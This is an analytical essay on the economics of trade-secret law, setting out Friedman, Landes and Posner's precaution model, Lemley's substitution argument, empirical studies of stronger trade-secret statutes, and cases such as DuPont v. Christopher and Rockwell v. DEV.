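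How much the law saves depends heavily on how likely theft would be without it. A $2 million roof is worth building for a $10 million secret only if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If aerial spying were rare even when lawful, so that an uncovered site had only a 15 per cent chance of losing its secret, DuPont would not have built a roof with or without the law. The law would still have made theft less likely, but it would not have saved the expense of a roof. Reverse engineering also reduces the value of a roof. If rivals had a 60 per cent chance of working out the process from the finished product, the roof would save only $1.8 million even without legal protection, so DuPont would not build it.

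Friedman, Landes and Posner call *Christopher* a sensible decision because denying protection might lead companies in DuPont's position to spend too much on roofs over construction sites. They do not estimate what a roof would have cost or how often companies photographed one another's plants, and the real figures are unknown.

### The airplane

Their argument about *Christopher* concerns the cost of the spying as well as the cost of the roof. Someone paid for an airplane, a pilot and a camera to take something of value from DuPont, and such spending is usually a waste for society. Making the spy liable would avoid both expenses.

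A driver has to slow down to avoid hitting pedestrians, which takes time, so economists ask whether the driver or the pedestrian can prevent the accident at lower cost. Theft differs from most accidents because the thief can prevent it by staying at home. Friedman and colleagues say that his cost of avoiding the harm is negative, because he saves whatever the theft would have cost him. The owner's precautions may be very expensive, so it makes sense to put the responsibility on the thief.

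The same comparison gives the opposite result for secrets that leak by accident. If companies were liable for using information that a competitor had let slip, they would have to check everything they heard for accidental disclosures. Being careful would cost the owner much less, so the law should leave the loss with him. The case of the engineer on the scheduled flight presumably belongs with these accidental leaks.

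Reverse engineering falls in between. A company knows when it is taking apart a rival's product and could easily stop, and the owner may spend a good deal on making the product difficult to study. Friedman and colleagues admit that this spending is a cost of allowing reverse engineering, but they still favour allowing it for two reasons. A ban could be expensive to enforce, because it may be hard to prove that a competitor used reverse engineering and not independent research. People who study a product also often find ways to improve it. Companies in an industry might all agree in advance to let one another reverse engineer their products, since each would expect to gain more than it lost.

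Friedman, Landes and Posner cite the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, in which Congress distinguished between pirating a chip's design and acceptable reverse engineering, which involves substantial investment and innovation. Because reverse engineering is expensive, competitors who rely on it cannot just free-ride on the first inventor's work. A law that punishes theft but not reverse engineering also gives a company that wants a rival's secret a reason to choose reverse engineering, the more useful method.

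Competitors could instead buy licences to study one another's products. But negotiating the licences might be costly, and a company that could not get one on good terms would have more reason to steal.

The paper's account of *Christopher* differs from the facts in one way that affects the argument. It describes a competitor of DuPont that hired a pilot and was held liable, but Goldberg wrote only of an "unknown third party" and ruled on a claim against the photographers. The decision therefore did not directly deter whoever paid for the flight, though it could do so indirectly if photographers refused such work or charged more for it. That would probably stop some flights, but a client with his own airplane and a good chance of staying anonymous would have much less to fear.

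A short flight must also have cost far less than a roof over a chemical plant, so most of the saving in this example comes from not building the roof. If DuPont would never have built one, the only saving left is the cost of the flight and of paying an engineer to interpret the pictures.

### Whose loss, and which precautions

Friedman and colleagues' model describes what is best for the owner. They point out that *L* is a private loss but not necessarily a social one, because rivals and consumers gain from a stolen secret. But inventors who expect theft have less reason to invent. Friedman and colleagues say that if these two effects happened to cancel out, one could analyse the theft of a secret like any other theft.

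In that case society would lose only what people spent on committing and preventing the theft. This strengthens the argument about the roof. DuPont's $2 million would have done nothing for society except discourage spies somewhat, and the law would save nearly all of it, less the cost of the courts. But it weakens the case for legal protection where the owner would take no precautions even without the law. If DuPont would have left the site open anyway and the law reduced the chance of theft from 15 to 10 per cent, DuPont would gain $500,000, while society would gain only the money that spies no longer spent.

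The paper does not consider secrets whose theft harms outsiders. For such secrets, legal protection can raise the expected cost to society. Suppose in the example that each theft costs society $50 million, of which DuPont bears only $10 million. Without legal protection, DuPont builds the roof, and society's expected cost is $2 million for the roof plus $2.5 million for the remaining 5 per cent risk, or $4.5 million. With legal protection, DuPont has no reason to pay for the roof, and the 10 per cent risk of theft has an expected cost to society of $5 million, which is $500,000 more than with the roof.

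Even for the owner, L\* may be no lower under present law than under a broader law that also banned reverse engineering, because companies now spend money on *y* that the broader law might save them. Friedman, Landes and Posner acknowledge this too, and rely on their other arguments for keeping reverse engineering lawful.

Friedman, Landes and Posner also concede that law and precautions could in theory be complements, so that stronger law would lead owners to spend more on precautions, but they think this unlikely. A company with no legal protection can do a great deal to prevent theft, such as investigating its employees more carefully or installing better security systems, and they expect it to take fewer such measures if thieves face legal sanctions.

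This argument seems right for a roof, which works whether or not anyone can sue. It is less convincing for precautions that help to catch the thief. Suppose that a $300,000 camera system would identify intruders but not keep them out. Knowing who took the secret is of little use unless DuPont can sue. If it can, the cameras might cut the chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent by deterring people who fear a lawsuit, for an expected saving of $500,000. The company would then have reason to buy cameras instead of a roof. Its total spending would still fall in this example, but a company that had never considered a roof would spend more. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy* warns that an overly strong trade-secret law could promote costly and socially inefficient security measures, the reverse of what Friedman and his co-authors expected.

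Friedman and colleagues call their analysis tentative and speculative, and conclude only that trade-secret law may be surprisingly efficient and deserves more study. Landes and Posner restated the economic analysis in 2003 in *The Economics of Trade Secrecy Law*, the thirteenth chapter of a book on intellectual property. Chally complains that the 1991 paper overlooks how courts have made the law inefficient. He blames their attempts to enforce commercial morality and wants them to stop.

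The paper appeared in a group of articles on intellectual property in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In the introduction to the group, *An Introduction to the Law and Economics of Intellectual Property*, Besen and Raskind (1991) found many of the paper's insights extremely useful but were "less sanguine" about how efficient intellectual property law is. They wrote that more empirical work would be necessary to establish either view. The criticism is fair because the model shows which way precautions should move under certain assumptions but does not measure what any company spent.

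Friedman and colleagues suggested a test. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had weaker trade-secret law than the United States, so companies there should have adapted in ways that made information more expensive to protect or use. A researcher could look for smaller research teams, more relatives in senior jobs, or tasks divided among more people. However, the comparison would be difficult to interpret. In a 1993 article cited by Lemley, Hideo Nakoshi discussed why Japan did without a trade-secret statute for so long. He thought long-term or lifetime employment had prevented many of the disputes that arise when employees change jobs. If so, Japanese companies may have kept their employees for life for reasons unrelated to trade-secret law, and therefore had little need of it. Or they may have kept them partly because the law was weak, in which case lifetime employment was itself a precaution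 and possibly a very expensive one.

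## Lemley's argument that legal protection replaces secrecy, and the evidence for it

Friedman, Landes and Posner's model includes what a company spends on guarding a secret and what it expects to lose if the secret gets out. It leaves out the good the information might do if the company told more people. Lemley, who teaches at Stanford Law School, thinks losing this benefit is the most important drawback of secrecy, and his defence of trade-secret law depends on it.

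Lemley argues that trade-secret law leads companies to share more information, even though it seems to reward concealment by letting them sue only over information they have kept secret. Without legal protection, companies that could hide their information would do so with walls, guards and tight restrictions on employees and business partners. Protection from the courts allows them to drop some of those restrictions, so more people get to use the information.

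Lemley mostly has in mind employees, suppliers, manufacturers and possible buyers. At one point he also counts "the benefits of public disclosure" among the things that excessive secrecy destroys. This goes too far, because a company that told the public would have no secret left to sue over.

Lemley concedes that trade-secret law still encourages some secrecy. Having no such law might be better if companies would then disclose their inventions freely, but he thinks they would hide them more thoroughly. He gives the same reply to Robert Bone, a critic of the law who had argued that the secrecy it induces would hold back innovation.

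### Why private secrecy is wasteful

Like Friedman and colleagues, Lemley supposes that DuPont might have built a roof if the law had not protected it, but he admits in a footnote that a roof might not have been enormously expensive. He writes that the better point is that it would be enormously expensive to guard against every possible way of prying.

This improves on Goldberg's argument. Suppose that spies could learn DuPont's process by flying over the site, watching it through a telescope, bribing a builder, questioning a supplier or searching the rubbish, and that blocking each method would cost $1 million. Stopping the airplane achieves little if the spy can use the telescope instead. DuPont would have to spend nearly $5 million or accept the risk, whereas a single rule against improper means covers all five methods and any that nobody has thought of. But a company with a $4 million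 secret would not spend $5 million on protecting it, with or without the law, so in that case the law would save nothing on precautions. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this section that have no source.)

Lemley gives three reasons why private efforts to keep secrets are inefficient. Going to court often costs less than taking precautions. A company also has to take precautions for every secret, but it has to sue only when someone takes a secret. And restrictions on staff and business partners make it harder to improve a secret invention and bring it to market.

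Lawsuits are expensive too. Lemley cites a 2007 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association, which put the median cost of a large trade-secret case at $1.75 million for each side if it went to trial. Suppose a company would have to spend $50,000 guarding each of its hundred secrets, or $5 million in all. If thieves take one secret and the case goes to trial, the two sides together spend $3.5 million, which is less than guarding the secrets would have cost. Two such trials would cost $7 million, which is more.

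Lemley's numerical argument therefore works only if theft is rare and stays rare after the company dismisses its guards. Many cases settle before trial, which helps his argument. But the company must still pay for whatever measures a court would consider reasonable, so the law never saves the whole $5 million.

Lemley also concedes that one fence may protect many secrets. A $500,000 fence that protects a hundred secrets costs only $5,000 for each, while the owner might have to sue separately over every secret that got out. But he argues that one fence is less likely to protect many secrets once a company discloses them to outsiders, as it generally must with the good ones.

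There is some evidence for this reply. *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, an article in the business magazine strategy+business, reports a 2010 review of almost 400 trade-secret cases in the federal courts. In more than 85 per cent of them, the wrongdoer was an employee or business partner of the owner. A fence does not stop people who are allowed inside. However, owners can sue only people they can identify, and a former engineer is easier to identify than a stranger who broke in. Outsiders may therefore account for a larger share of all thefts than of those that reach court.

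Lemley considers the restrictions on staff and partners the most important of his three reasons. Rønde's *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001) uses a theoretical model to show why a company might impose them. If the law protects secrets weakly and competitors can hire away employees, the company may do best by sharing its secrets with fewer employees, even though it then produces less efficiently. It can also divide the information among employees, so that a competitor who hires one engineer gets only part of the process. In the model, this is more profitable than giving some employees more information than others.

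In his model, the restrictions are most worthwhile when they reduce efficiency only slightly and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. Presumably, when competition is very tough, profits are so low that a secret is worth little to a rival, and when it is very weak, a rival who learns the secret does little harm.

Barrera and Waldman (2019) make a related argument about suppliers. A company that buys components may have to share secrets with its supplier, which makes a leak more likely. Some companies, especially in high-technology industries, will therefore make the components themselves. If a specialist could have made them better or more cheaply, secrecy has left the company with worse or more expensive components.

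Lemley adds that companies ignore some of the harm their secrecy causes. Even if a roof had been worth its price to DuPont, he writes, it would have restricted the flow of information, a loss DuPont had no reason to consider. But the roof is a poor example, because almost anyone who learned the process from the air would be either a spy, whom the law is also supposed to stop, or a passenger on a scheduled flight who saw it by chance. The public would therefore learn hardly more from an open site that nobody may photograph than from a covered one.

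The argument is much stronger for an engineer whose employer does not trust her with the whole process. She would do nothing wrong by knowing it, and she might improve it, which would benefit both her employer and its customers.

### What the owner can recover

In the 1991 model, the law reduces precautions by deterring thieves. Risch (2007), in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, adds that it can reduce them by compensating owners. An owner who would bear nearly every loss without trade-secret law bears only the losses from accidental disclosure, undetected theft, and failing to protect the secret adequately. Since the owner has less to lose, it should spend less on protection and direct a larger share of that spending towards preventing accidents and detecting theft.

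Risch accepts that thieves may succeed more often as a result. He still thinks the law is worthwhile, because without it owners and thieves would keep spending more to counter each other, with no benefit to society.

How much an owner can save on precautions depends partly on how likely it is to be compensated for a theft. Suppose a secret is worth $10 million, the owner has a 40 per cent chance of identifying a thief, and a court would then award half the loss. Suing would recover an average of $2 million per theft, before legal fees. The owner would still lose more than $8 million on average after paying those fees, so compensation alone gives it little reason to dismiss its guards. Most of the saving would have to come from deterrence, as Friedman and colleagues supposed.

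### Selling an idea without giving it away

Sometimes an inventor can profit from an idea only by selling it to someone better placed to use it. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with such sales, now called Arrow's information paradox. Suppose a retired engineer knows how to halve the fuel a brick kiln burns, and offers to tell a brickmaker for $1 million. The brickmaker will not pay until she knows whether the idea is any good, but once he has explained it, she no longer needs to pay.

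If the law forbids the brickmaker to use what she learns in confidence, the engineer can explain his idea first and negotiate afterwards. Lemley calls this a partial solution to the paradox. Trade-secret law is therefore useful even where nobody would have built a wall. Without it, the engineer could have protected his idea at no expense by saying nothing, but the brickmaker would have gone on using twice the fuel.

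The engineer could instead ask the brickmaker to sign a promise of secrecy before he tells her anything. She may refuse, because she does not know what she would be promising not to use, and it might be something she is already working on. Lemley reports that venture capitalists and Hollywood executives are notorious for refusing to sign such agreements before they read business plans or scripts. The parties could limit the promise to real trade secrets, but that would only copy the existing law into a contract.

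Trade-secret law also goes further than a contract, because it can bind people who promised the engineer nothing, and a court can infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances. In *Smith v. Dravo*, the 1953 decision that Winfrey cited, two companies discussed the sale of a business without signing a secrecy agreement. Dravo rejected the proposal on 30 January, announced the next day that it would compete, and launched its own product five days after that. The court held Dravo liable. Lemley finds Dravo's behaviour troubling too, but he thinks the court protected too much, including the dimensions of shipping containers that were already on the market.

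The venture capitalists pose a problem for Lemley's argument. It is hard to see why a court should infer a promise of secrecy from an investor who expressly refused to make one. Yet according to a source Lemley cites, these investors require extensive confidential information before they invest, and entrepreneurs evidently provide it. Perhaps the law reassures them, but they may also be relying on the investor's reputation, or need the money badly enough to take the risk.

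### Which inventions the argument covers

A company overspends on secrecy only if it can keep the secret, so Lemley sorts inventions by how easily a customer could learn them from the product.

Self-disclosing inventions, such as the wheel and the paper clip, reveal themselves to anyone who sees them. No company would spend money on hiding a paper clip that it meant to sell, so trade-secret law has no wasteful precautions to prevent. The inventor can get a patent or hope to profit from being first. (Several people did claim to have invented the paper clip, and they fought over the rights in court.)

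Concealable inventions are those that a customer cannot discover from the product. Lemley's examples include chemical processes and the formula for Coca-Cola. Companies may prefer to keep such inventions secret even when they could patent them, because courts may hold a patent invalid, rivals may find a way around it, and it will expire. Lemley's argument works best for these inventions, which include DuPont's methanol process.

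Some inventions fall in between, because a customer could discover them only with difficulty. A software company writes source code, which programmers can read, and sells object code, which computers run. A determined buyer may be able to work out the source code from the object code. If the company would have kept the source code secret anyway, trade-secret law reduces its precautions. But if it would otherwise have patented and published the invention, the law may lead it to choose secrecy instead. Lemley admits that he cannot tell which effect is larger.

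Lemley argues that the law's weakness limits the second effect. Because anyone may reverse engineer a product or discover its secret independently, a company with an invention of this kind has good reason to prefer a patent. He cites Petra Moser's study of more than 7,000 British and American inventions from 1851 to 1915, which found that inventors turned from secrecy to patents as reverse engineering became easier. Her results suggest that inventors do choose between the two in this way, but they do not measure how stronger trade-secret law changes that choice.

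This sorting also explains why Lemley wants courts to insist that the information was secret. If anyone could claim rights in public information, people would hesitate to use anything they had not developed themselves. The secrecy requirement excludes inventions like the paper clip while protecting those like the chemical process, whose owner might otherwise have gone too far to hide it.

But a product can contain inventions of more than one kind. A chemist might identify the ingredients of a new paint in a week and still not know the temperature at which the manufacturer mixed it. The manufacturer would keep guarding its factory but have no reason to guard the list of ingredients. Lemley's argument therefore applies more readily to separate pieces of information than to whole products.

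### The evidence that Lemley offers

To support his theory, Lemley needs evidence that companies spend more on secrecy when the law does not protect them. He offers several examples but admits that none of his evidence is perfect.

Lemley begins with the guilds of medieval Europe, which developed technical knowledge and, lacking legal means to protect it, severely limited the movement of workers and the growth of competing firms. But guilds were also cartels, and would have wanted to keep out competitors even without secrets to protect, because fewer competitors meant higher prices. Lemley himself notes that by the Renaissance most European states had laws against using a guild's secret processes without permission, and that governments as well as guilds restricted the movement of workers. It is therefore hard to say whether guild restrictions substituted for law or were partly a product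 of it.

Lemley's best evidence comes from Sherwood's *Intellectual property and economic development* (1990), which draws partly on case materials from Brazil and Mexico. Both countries had weak legal protection for trade secrets, and companies could not always rely on the courts. In Lemley's summary, companies there were less willing to let outside manufacturers use their secret processes, even when the outsiders could have used them more efficiently. Some built walls and fences and hired armed guards. Others employed relatives instead of strangers who would have done the job better. These responses are close to those Friedman and colleagues predicted a year later.

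Lemley cites seven pages of Sherwood's book but does not say how many companies Sherwood studied or how he chose them, and Lemley does not compare them with similar companies in a country with stronger law. The companies may also have had reasons other than secrecy for their practices. Armed guards protect payrolls and machinery too, and a company may employ relatives because it cannot trust strangers with its money. If the courts were generally unreliable, a company would have hesitated to hire an outside manufacturer even with no secret to lose, because it could not count on enforcing the contract.

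The reluctance to reveal secret processes to manufacturers is stronger evidence than the walls and guards, because it concerns information specifically. But it shows the effect of companies being unable to use the courts, which is different from the effect of having no trade-secret statute.

A third example is a client of Risch's in China that, according to Lemley, spent extraordinary amounts on protecting its secrets, installing fingerprint scanners, limiting internet access and filtering outgoing email. But this is one company, described by its lawyer, and firms in countries with strong trade-secret law use the same methods. The Coca-Cola Company keeps its formula in a vault, although American courts have treated the formula as a trade secret. The example would be better evidence if the client had taken fewer precautions at an American site with equally valuable secrets.

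Lemley also gives the example of American breakfast cereal makers, taken from a book by the journalist Michael Pollan. These companies go to great lengths to hide new products and design them in their own machine shops, though specialists could presumably do it better. This secrecy gains them only a few months before competitors copy the cereal. Lemley acknowledges that the example can also count against his argument, since the companies do not seem to trust trade-secret law enough to rely on it.

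The cereal makers may be responding to the limits of the law. Competitors can lawfully buy a box and imitate the cereal, and they can start sooner if they hear an innocent rumour about it. A company that profits from a few months' head start has good reason to guard against such rumours, which no lawsuit would stop.

Lemley also cites California as an example of substitution. The state forbids most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors but lets companies sue over information that is actually secret. This shows that a state can replace a private restriction with a legal claim, but because companies in California had no choice, it is not evidence that they would give up the restriction voluntarily.

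### Studies of stronger laws

Later researchers have had better comparisons because American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times during the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. The Act generally strengthened protection, for instance by treating the mere acquisition of a secret by improper means as misappropriation. Researchers can therefore compare how companies changed after their state adopted the Act with how companies changed over the same period in states that had not yet adopted it. The comparison is informative if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

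Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach (2025), in *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms*, used this method to study whether companies share more information internally when the law protects it better. They measured the share of a company's sites that had joined its enterprise management system, the software that lets different parts of a company use common records. That share rose after states adopted the Act. It rose more at companies that had more to lose from a leak, as one would expect if fear of leaks had kept sites from sharing records. Andreicovici and colleagues also found that the quality of companies' internal information and decisions improved.

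This is much better evidence than the guilds. It supports Lemley's claim that companies share more when the law protects them, and suggests that the sharing is useful. But it does not show that they spend less on precautions. The law may have increased both sharing and precautions. A company that connects twenty factories to one system may require stronger passwords, add monitoring and expand its security department, because a thief who gets in can now learn much more.

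The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allowed a different comparison, because it added more protection in states whose own law had been weak. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, studied its effect on hydraulic fracturing, in which companies force fluid into rock to release oil and gas. Most of the relevant states require companies to disclose the fluid's ingredients unless they are trade secrets, and some require companies to justify that claim. The researchers used records from those states for 2014 to 2018 to identify which wells used secret ingredients.

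The use of secret ingredients rose by 22 percentage points after the federal Act in states where protection had been weaker. Use of secret ingredients that were new to the company rose by one percentage point, from 0.1 per cent. Wells with secret ingredients were more productive on average, but the Act did little to increase that advantage.

Stronger law led to more secrets, but this may not contradict Lemley. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found no evidence that companies had introduced fewer new disclosed ingredients, and little sign that they had turned from patents to secrecy. The new secrets may therefore have been additional inventions, or inventions that companies had previously been afraid to use, since pumping a secret fluid into a customer's well exposes it to more people than leaving the recipe in a laboratory.

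Two further results fit Lemley's theory. The increase was larger where the fracturing companies had less reason to trust their customers, and in states less willing to enforce agreements that prevent employees from joining competitors. One would expect both results if the law can partly substitute for trust and restrictive contracts, although they do not show that any company relaxed its restrictions after 2016.

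Keeping more secrets could also raise the total cost of guarding them. Suppose a company spends $100,000 to protect each of ten secrets, or $1 million in total. Stronger law lets it spend only $60,000 on each but makes it worthwhile to keep twenty, so its total spending rises to $1.2 million. Lemley would be right that legal protection reduces spending on each secret, but someone who looked only at the company's security budget would conclude that law and precautions were complements. The extra $200,000 might be well spent if the ten new secrets were useful inventions.

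*Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets* (2026) also studies the federal Act and finds that publicly listed American companies declared more trade secrets after it passed. The companies may have kept more secrets, or they may have become more willing to mention the ones they had. The number of declarations does not measure what a company spent on guarding its secrets.

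Cunningham and Kapacinskaite summarise other studies as finding that stronger trade-secret law tends to increase research spending and, in some industries, to reduce patenting. *Secrecy and Patents*, which used differences in when states adopted the Uniform Act and where manufacturers did their research, explains why stronger protection could either reduce or increase patenting. Companies may keep secret some technologies they would otherwise have patented, but they may also bring more products to market and patent some of those.

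These studies help show whether the law encourages invention, but they do not test whether it leads companies to take fewer precautions. A company might spend more on research because it expects to keep the profits, and still employ the same number of guards. Surveys have a similar limitation. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite cite one in which 52 per cent of American companies that do research called trade secrets important for protecting their intellectual property, more than twice the figure for patents. The survey shows how much companies rely on secrecy in a country with strong trade-secret law, but not whether they would rely on it more without that law.

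Trust may also matter more than law inside a company. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) examines the choice between letting employees communicate freely, which helps them make decisions and innovate, and restricting communication for security. Evidence from HP Labs, a corporate research laboratory, suggested that it was important to have trustworthy employees who had absorbed the company's codes of behaviour. If employees keep secrets mainly because they think they should, stronger law may change their employer's precautions very little.

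None of these researchers measured what companies spent on guards, locks or monitoring before and after trade-secret law became stronger. The central claim that the law reduces precautions therefore rests mostly on theory and on examples such as Sherwood's.

This should be measurable, at least for computer security. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* examines state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches, and finds that companies facing stricter versions of the law, or a higher risk of a breach, increased their investment in security. The result does not predict what trade-secret law would do, because disclosure laws put pressure on the company that loses the data, whereas trade-secret law threatens the person who takes it. But a researcher could use similar measures of investment to study the Uniform Act, the federal Act of 2016 or the European Union's trade-secrets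 directive of the same year.

A good study would measure security spending, how many employees had access to each secret, and how much work the company gave to outsiders. Security budgets alone omit the losses that occur when an engineer knows only half a process, or when a company makes a component that a specialist could have made more cheaply. If spending fell after the law became stronger, the study would also have to determine whether companies feared theft less or had merely learned how few precautions a court would accept.

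## How much self-protection courts still require

If trade-secret law is useful because it lets owners spend less on precautions, it seems strange that courts refuse to protect owners who spend too little. Suppose a company could safely dismiss a guard who costs $100,000 a year, because the threat of a lawsuit is enough to keep thieves away. If a court would then say that the company had not taken reasonable measures, the threat is empty. The company has to keep the guard in order to keep its right to sue, and the law has saved it nothing. (This figure is invented, as are the others in this section that have no source.)

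Posner, as a judge, wrote the best-known defence of the requirement in the same year he, Friedman and Landes published their model.

### Rockwell's drawings

Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and replacement parts. It often hired independent machine shops, which it called vendors, to make the parts. Each vendor needed a drawing that gave the part's materials, dimensions, tolerances and methods of manufacture. Rockwell believed that nobody could learn how to make a part by studying it, so a competitor would need the drawing too.

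Two employees with access to the drawings later worked for a competitor, DEV. One left Rockwell in 1975 and became DEV's president three years later. The other joined him the following year, after a security guard caught him removing drawings from Rockwell's plant and Rockwell fired him. Rockwell sued in 1984 and found that DEV had 600 drawings of parts, including 100 of Rockwell's. DEV said it had obtained them lawfully from Rockwell's customers or vendors, but it could not show which ones.

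Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault, in a building that only authorised employees could enter. Its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign drawings out, but they could make copies, which they were supposed to destroy after use. Vendors signed confidentiality agreements too, and could also make copies. The agreements required them to return the drawings after filling an order, but Rockwell did not insist, since it might order the same part again. It even let vendors that lost a bid keep the drawings, because they might win the next one. Tens of thousands of copies were therefore outside the vault, many of them outside the company.

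In *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*, the trial judge thought Rockwell had been so careless with its secrets that she ruled for DEV without a trial. Posner (1991), writing for a federal appeals court, reversed her decision. He wrote that a company does not forfeit protection by giving secrets to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose, and that doing so is often necessary to use a secret efficiently. Rockwell could obviously have done more, but the question was whether the extra security would have been worth its cost. A judge can answer that without a trial only in an extreme case.

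Posner counted the disruption that security measures cause as well as their price. If Rockwell had forbidden copying, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing. Vendors could hardly have made the parts, and Rockwell might have had to make them itself. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". Posner used this disruption to decide how much an owner must do to protect a secret, and Lemley later emphasised it in defending trade-secret law as a whole.

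### What precautions prove

Posner gave two reasons for treating precautions as evidence. One is that they help show how the defendant got the secret. Rockwell could not prove directly that anyone at DEV had stolen the hundred drawings, but the harder Rockwell had made them to obtain honestly, the more likely it was that DEV had obtained them dishonestly. Suppose that when owners leave drawings lying around, 80 of every 100 rivals who have one got it lawfully, but when owners lock them up, only 10 did. A jury that knows Rockwell used a vault can reasonably suspect a rival that cannot explain where its copies came from.

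The argument that precautions help prove theft works well for Rockwell but would have done little for DuPont, which already had direct evidence. Everyone knew how the Christophers had obtained their photographs, and a fence around the plant would not have made that clearer.

Posner's other reason was that precautions show the secret has real value. Courts are expensive, and he saw no reason to use them to protect Rockwell's drawings if the company had spent very little on protecting them itself.

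Low spending on precautions may not mean that a secret has little value, because an owner may spend little when it expects the law to protect it. Friedman, Landes and Posner predicted this and considered it one of the law's main benefits. A company that leaves a building site unroofed because photographers fear a lawsuit may still have a very valuable process. Expensive precautions would be the most convincing evidence of value to a court, since anyone can stamp "confidential" on a worthless document, but they are also the spending that the law is supposed to make unnecessary.

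There is usually other evidence of value. Few companies would spend $1.75 million, the median cost of a trial in the survey Lemley cited, to litigate over information that was worth nothing to them.

Posner also thought the requirement prevented windfalls. If Rockwell had given the drawings to its customers without restrictions, DEV could have obtained them lawfully from those customers. Rockwell would have been no worse off if DEV had stolen them instead, so any damages would have been a windfall. He compared awarding damages in that case to punishing someone for stealing property that its owner had abandoned.

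Courts have good reason to deny protection once a secret has got out, but that reason doesn't apply to a careless owner whose secret luckily stayed secret. Suppose an engineer leaves a drawing on an unlocked desk for ten years, and the first outsider to look at it is a thief. The owner has lost something real, because the thief could not have got a copy anywhere else. The separate rule that the information must be secret already denies protection to owners who have given theirs away.

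### Whether the requirement should exist

In 1980, Kitch doubted that it made sense to require proof of precautions, except perhaps as evidence that a secret existed. Lemley agrees, writing that if trade-secret law is meant to reduce investment in secrecy, there is no reason to insist on a minimum investment for its own sake. He thinks the requirement comes from contributory negligence, an old doctrine that denied compensation to people who had helped to cause their own injuries. That doctrine fits theft badly, because a householder who forgets to lock his door still owns what a burglar takes and, as Friedman and colleagues pointed out, the thief can prevent the loss by not stealing.

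Lemley considers another possible reason to require precautions, which is that they warn people that information is secret and so keep them from taking it by mistake. He replies that only some precautions do this and that some defendants already know they are taking a secret. He thinks it would be more logical to require proof of what the defendant knew.

He may dismiss this justification too quickly. If a company hands a supplier two hundred documents and marks none of them, the supplier has to ask about each one or risk a lawsuit. The company could have stamped the six that mattered in a few minutes. Requiring the stamp saves more effort than it takes, the same reasoning Friedman, Landes and Posner used to leave the loss from accidental disclosure with the owner. But this supports only measures that take little effort and tell honest people where the secrets are, not guards or roofs, whose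 main purpose is to stop people who already know where they are.

Rockwell had put the same confidentiality notice on its secret drawings and on assembly instructions that were not secret. DEV suggested that a company that claims too much in this way should lose all trade-secret protection. Posner rejected this because a company would then lose its rights if it stamped every document and look sloppy if it did not. Lemley adds that companies regularly label things secret that clearly are not, so a label alone is weak evidence that a secret exists.

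Lemley would therefore treat precautions only as evidence. The Restatement of Torts, on which Goldberg relied, took this approach, listing the owner's measures among six factors for deciding whether information is a trade secret. The later Restatement of Unfair Competition added that an owner may not need to show specific precautions if the information's value and secrecy are clear. The Uniform Act instead made reasonable efforts to maintain secrecy a separate requirement, which Lemley considers a mistake.

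The choice between the Uniform Act and the Restatement may matter little here. In *Indecision*, a 2013 student article, Meade argues that courts apply the self-protection requirement the same way in practice under both. They look loosely at the circumstances and decide whether the owner acted reasonably. Meade complains that the results are inconsistent, even within a single jurisdiction, so no owner can be sure of having done enough. An owner who guesses wrong loses both the secret and whatever it spent on protecting it.

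This uncertainty can also make owners spend too much on precautions. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of needing to sue over a secret and would recover $5 million if it won. A $200,000 security audit would not prevent any theft, but it would raise the company's chance of winning from 70 to 95 per cent because a court would be more likely to find its precautions reasonable. The audit would increase the company's expected recovery by $250,000, so the company would pay for it even though society gains nothing from it.

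Meade wants courts to ask what a reasonable company in the same industry would do to protect its secrets. That standard would be easier to predict, and it would probably have helped DuPont if other chemical companies also left their building sites uncovered. But an industry's habits may be wasteful. If every cereal maker runs its own machine shop for fear of leaks, a new company might have to build one to meet the standard.

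A 1992 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, quoted by Lemley, argued that courts should require owners to do more, taking precautions up to the point where their marginal cost equals the marginal expected loss from misappropriation. Lemley says that this "makes no sense" because it would use up all the profit from protecting a secret. That objection is overstated. Suppose the first $100,000 of precautions prevents $3 million in expected losses, the next $100,000 prevents $400,000, and a third $100,000 prevents only $90,000. The owner would stop after spending $200,000 to prevent $3.4 million in expected losses, which leaves most of the profit intact.

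A better objection is that the expected loss depends on whether courts count the law's deterrent effect. In the earlier example, a $2 million roof saved DuPont $4.5 million in expected losses if aerial photography was lawful, but only $500,000 if it was illegal, because the law had already deterred most photographers. If courts use the first figure, DuPont must build the roof to get protection and the law saves it nothing on precautions, whereas the second figure lets DuPont leave the site open.

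Posner's test has the same gap. He asked whether more security would have been worth its cost, but did not say whether to measure the benefit with or without the threat of a lawsuit. To preserve the savings described in his 1991 paper with his co-authors, a court would have to assume that the law protects the secret and then decide whether more precautions would still have been worthwhile. The requirement would then add little expense for a sensible owner, who would have taken the same precautions anyway. This is probably the best way to reconcile the opinion with the paper, but the opinion does not commit courts to it.

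### DuPont's rule in later cases

Goldberg excused DuPont from building a roof because he thought the expense was unreasonable. The official comments to the Uniform Act adopt this view, citing the DuPont decision and stating that courts do not require "extreme and unduly expensive procedures" against "flagrant industrial espionage".

That sentence concerns only flagrant espionage. It does not cover how carefully an owner must supervise its own employees and suppliers, who are the more likely culprits. The drafters did write that controlled disclosure to employees and licensees is consistent with secrecy. Rockwell could have relied on this for its vendors, though DEV would have replied that Rockwell had little control over drawings it never asked the vendors to return.

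The Supreme Court considered aerial photography in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), but the photographer in that case worked for the government. Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan, so the agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over it. Dow guarded the perimeter and investigated low-flying aircraft, but it had left much of its equipment in the open and said that covering it would be prohibitively expensive. The Court held, five to four, that taking the pictures was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the agency had not needed a warrant.

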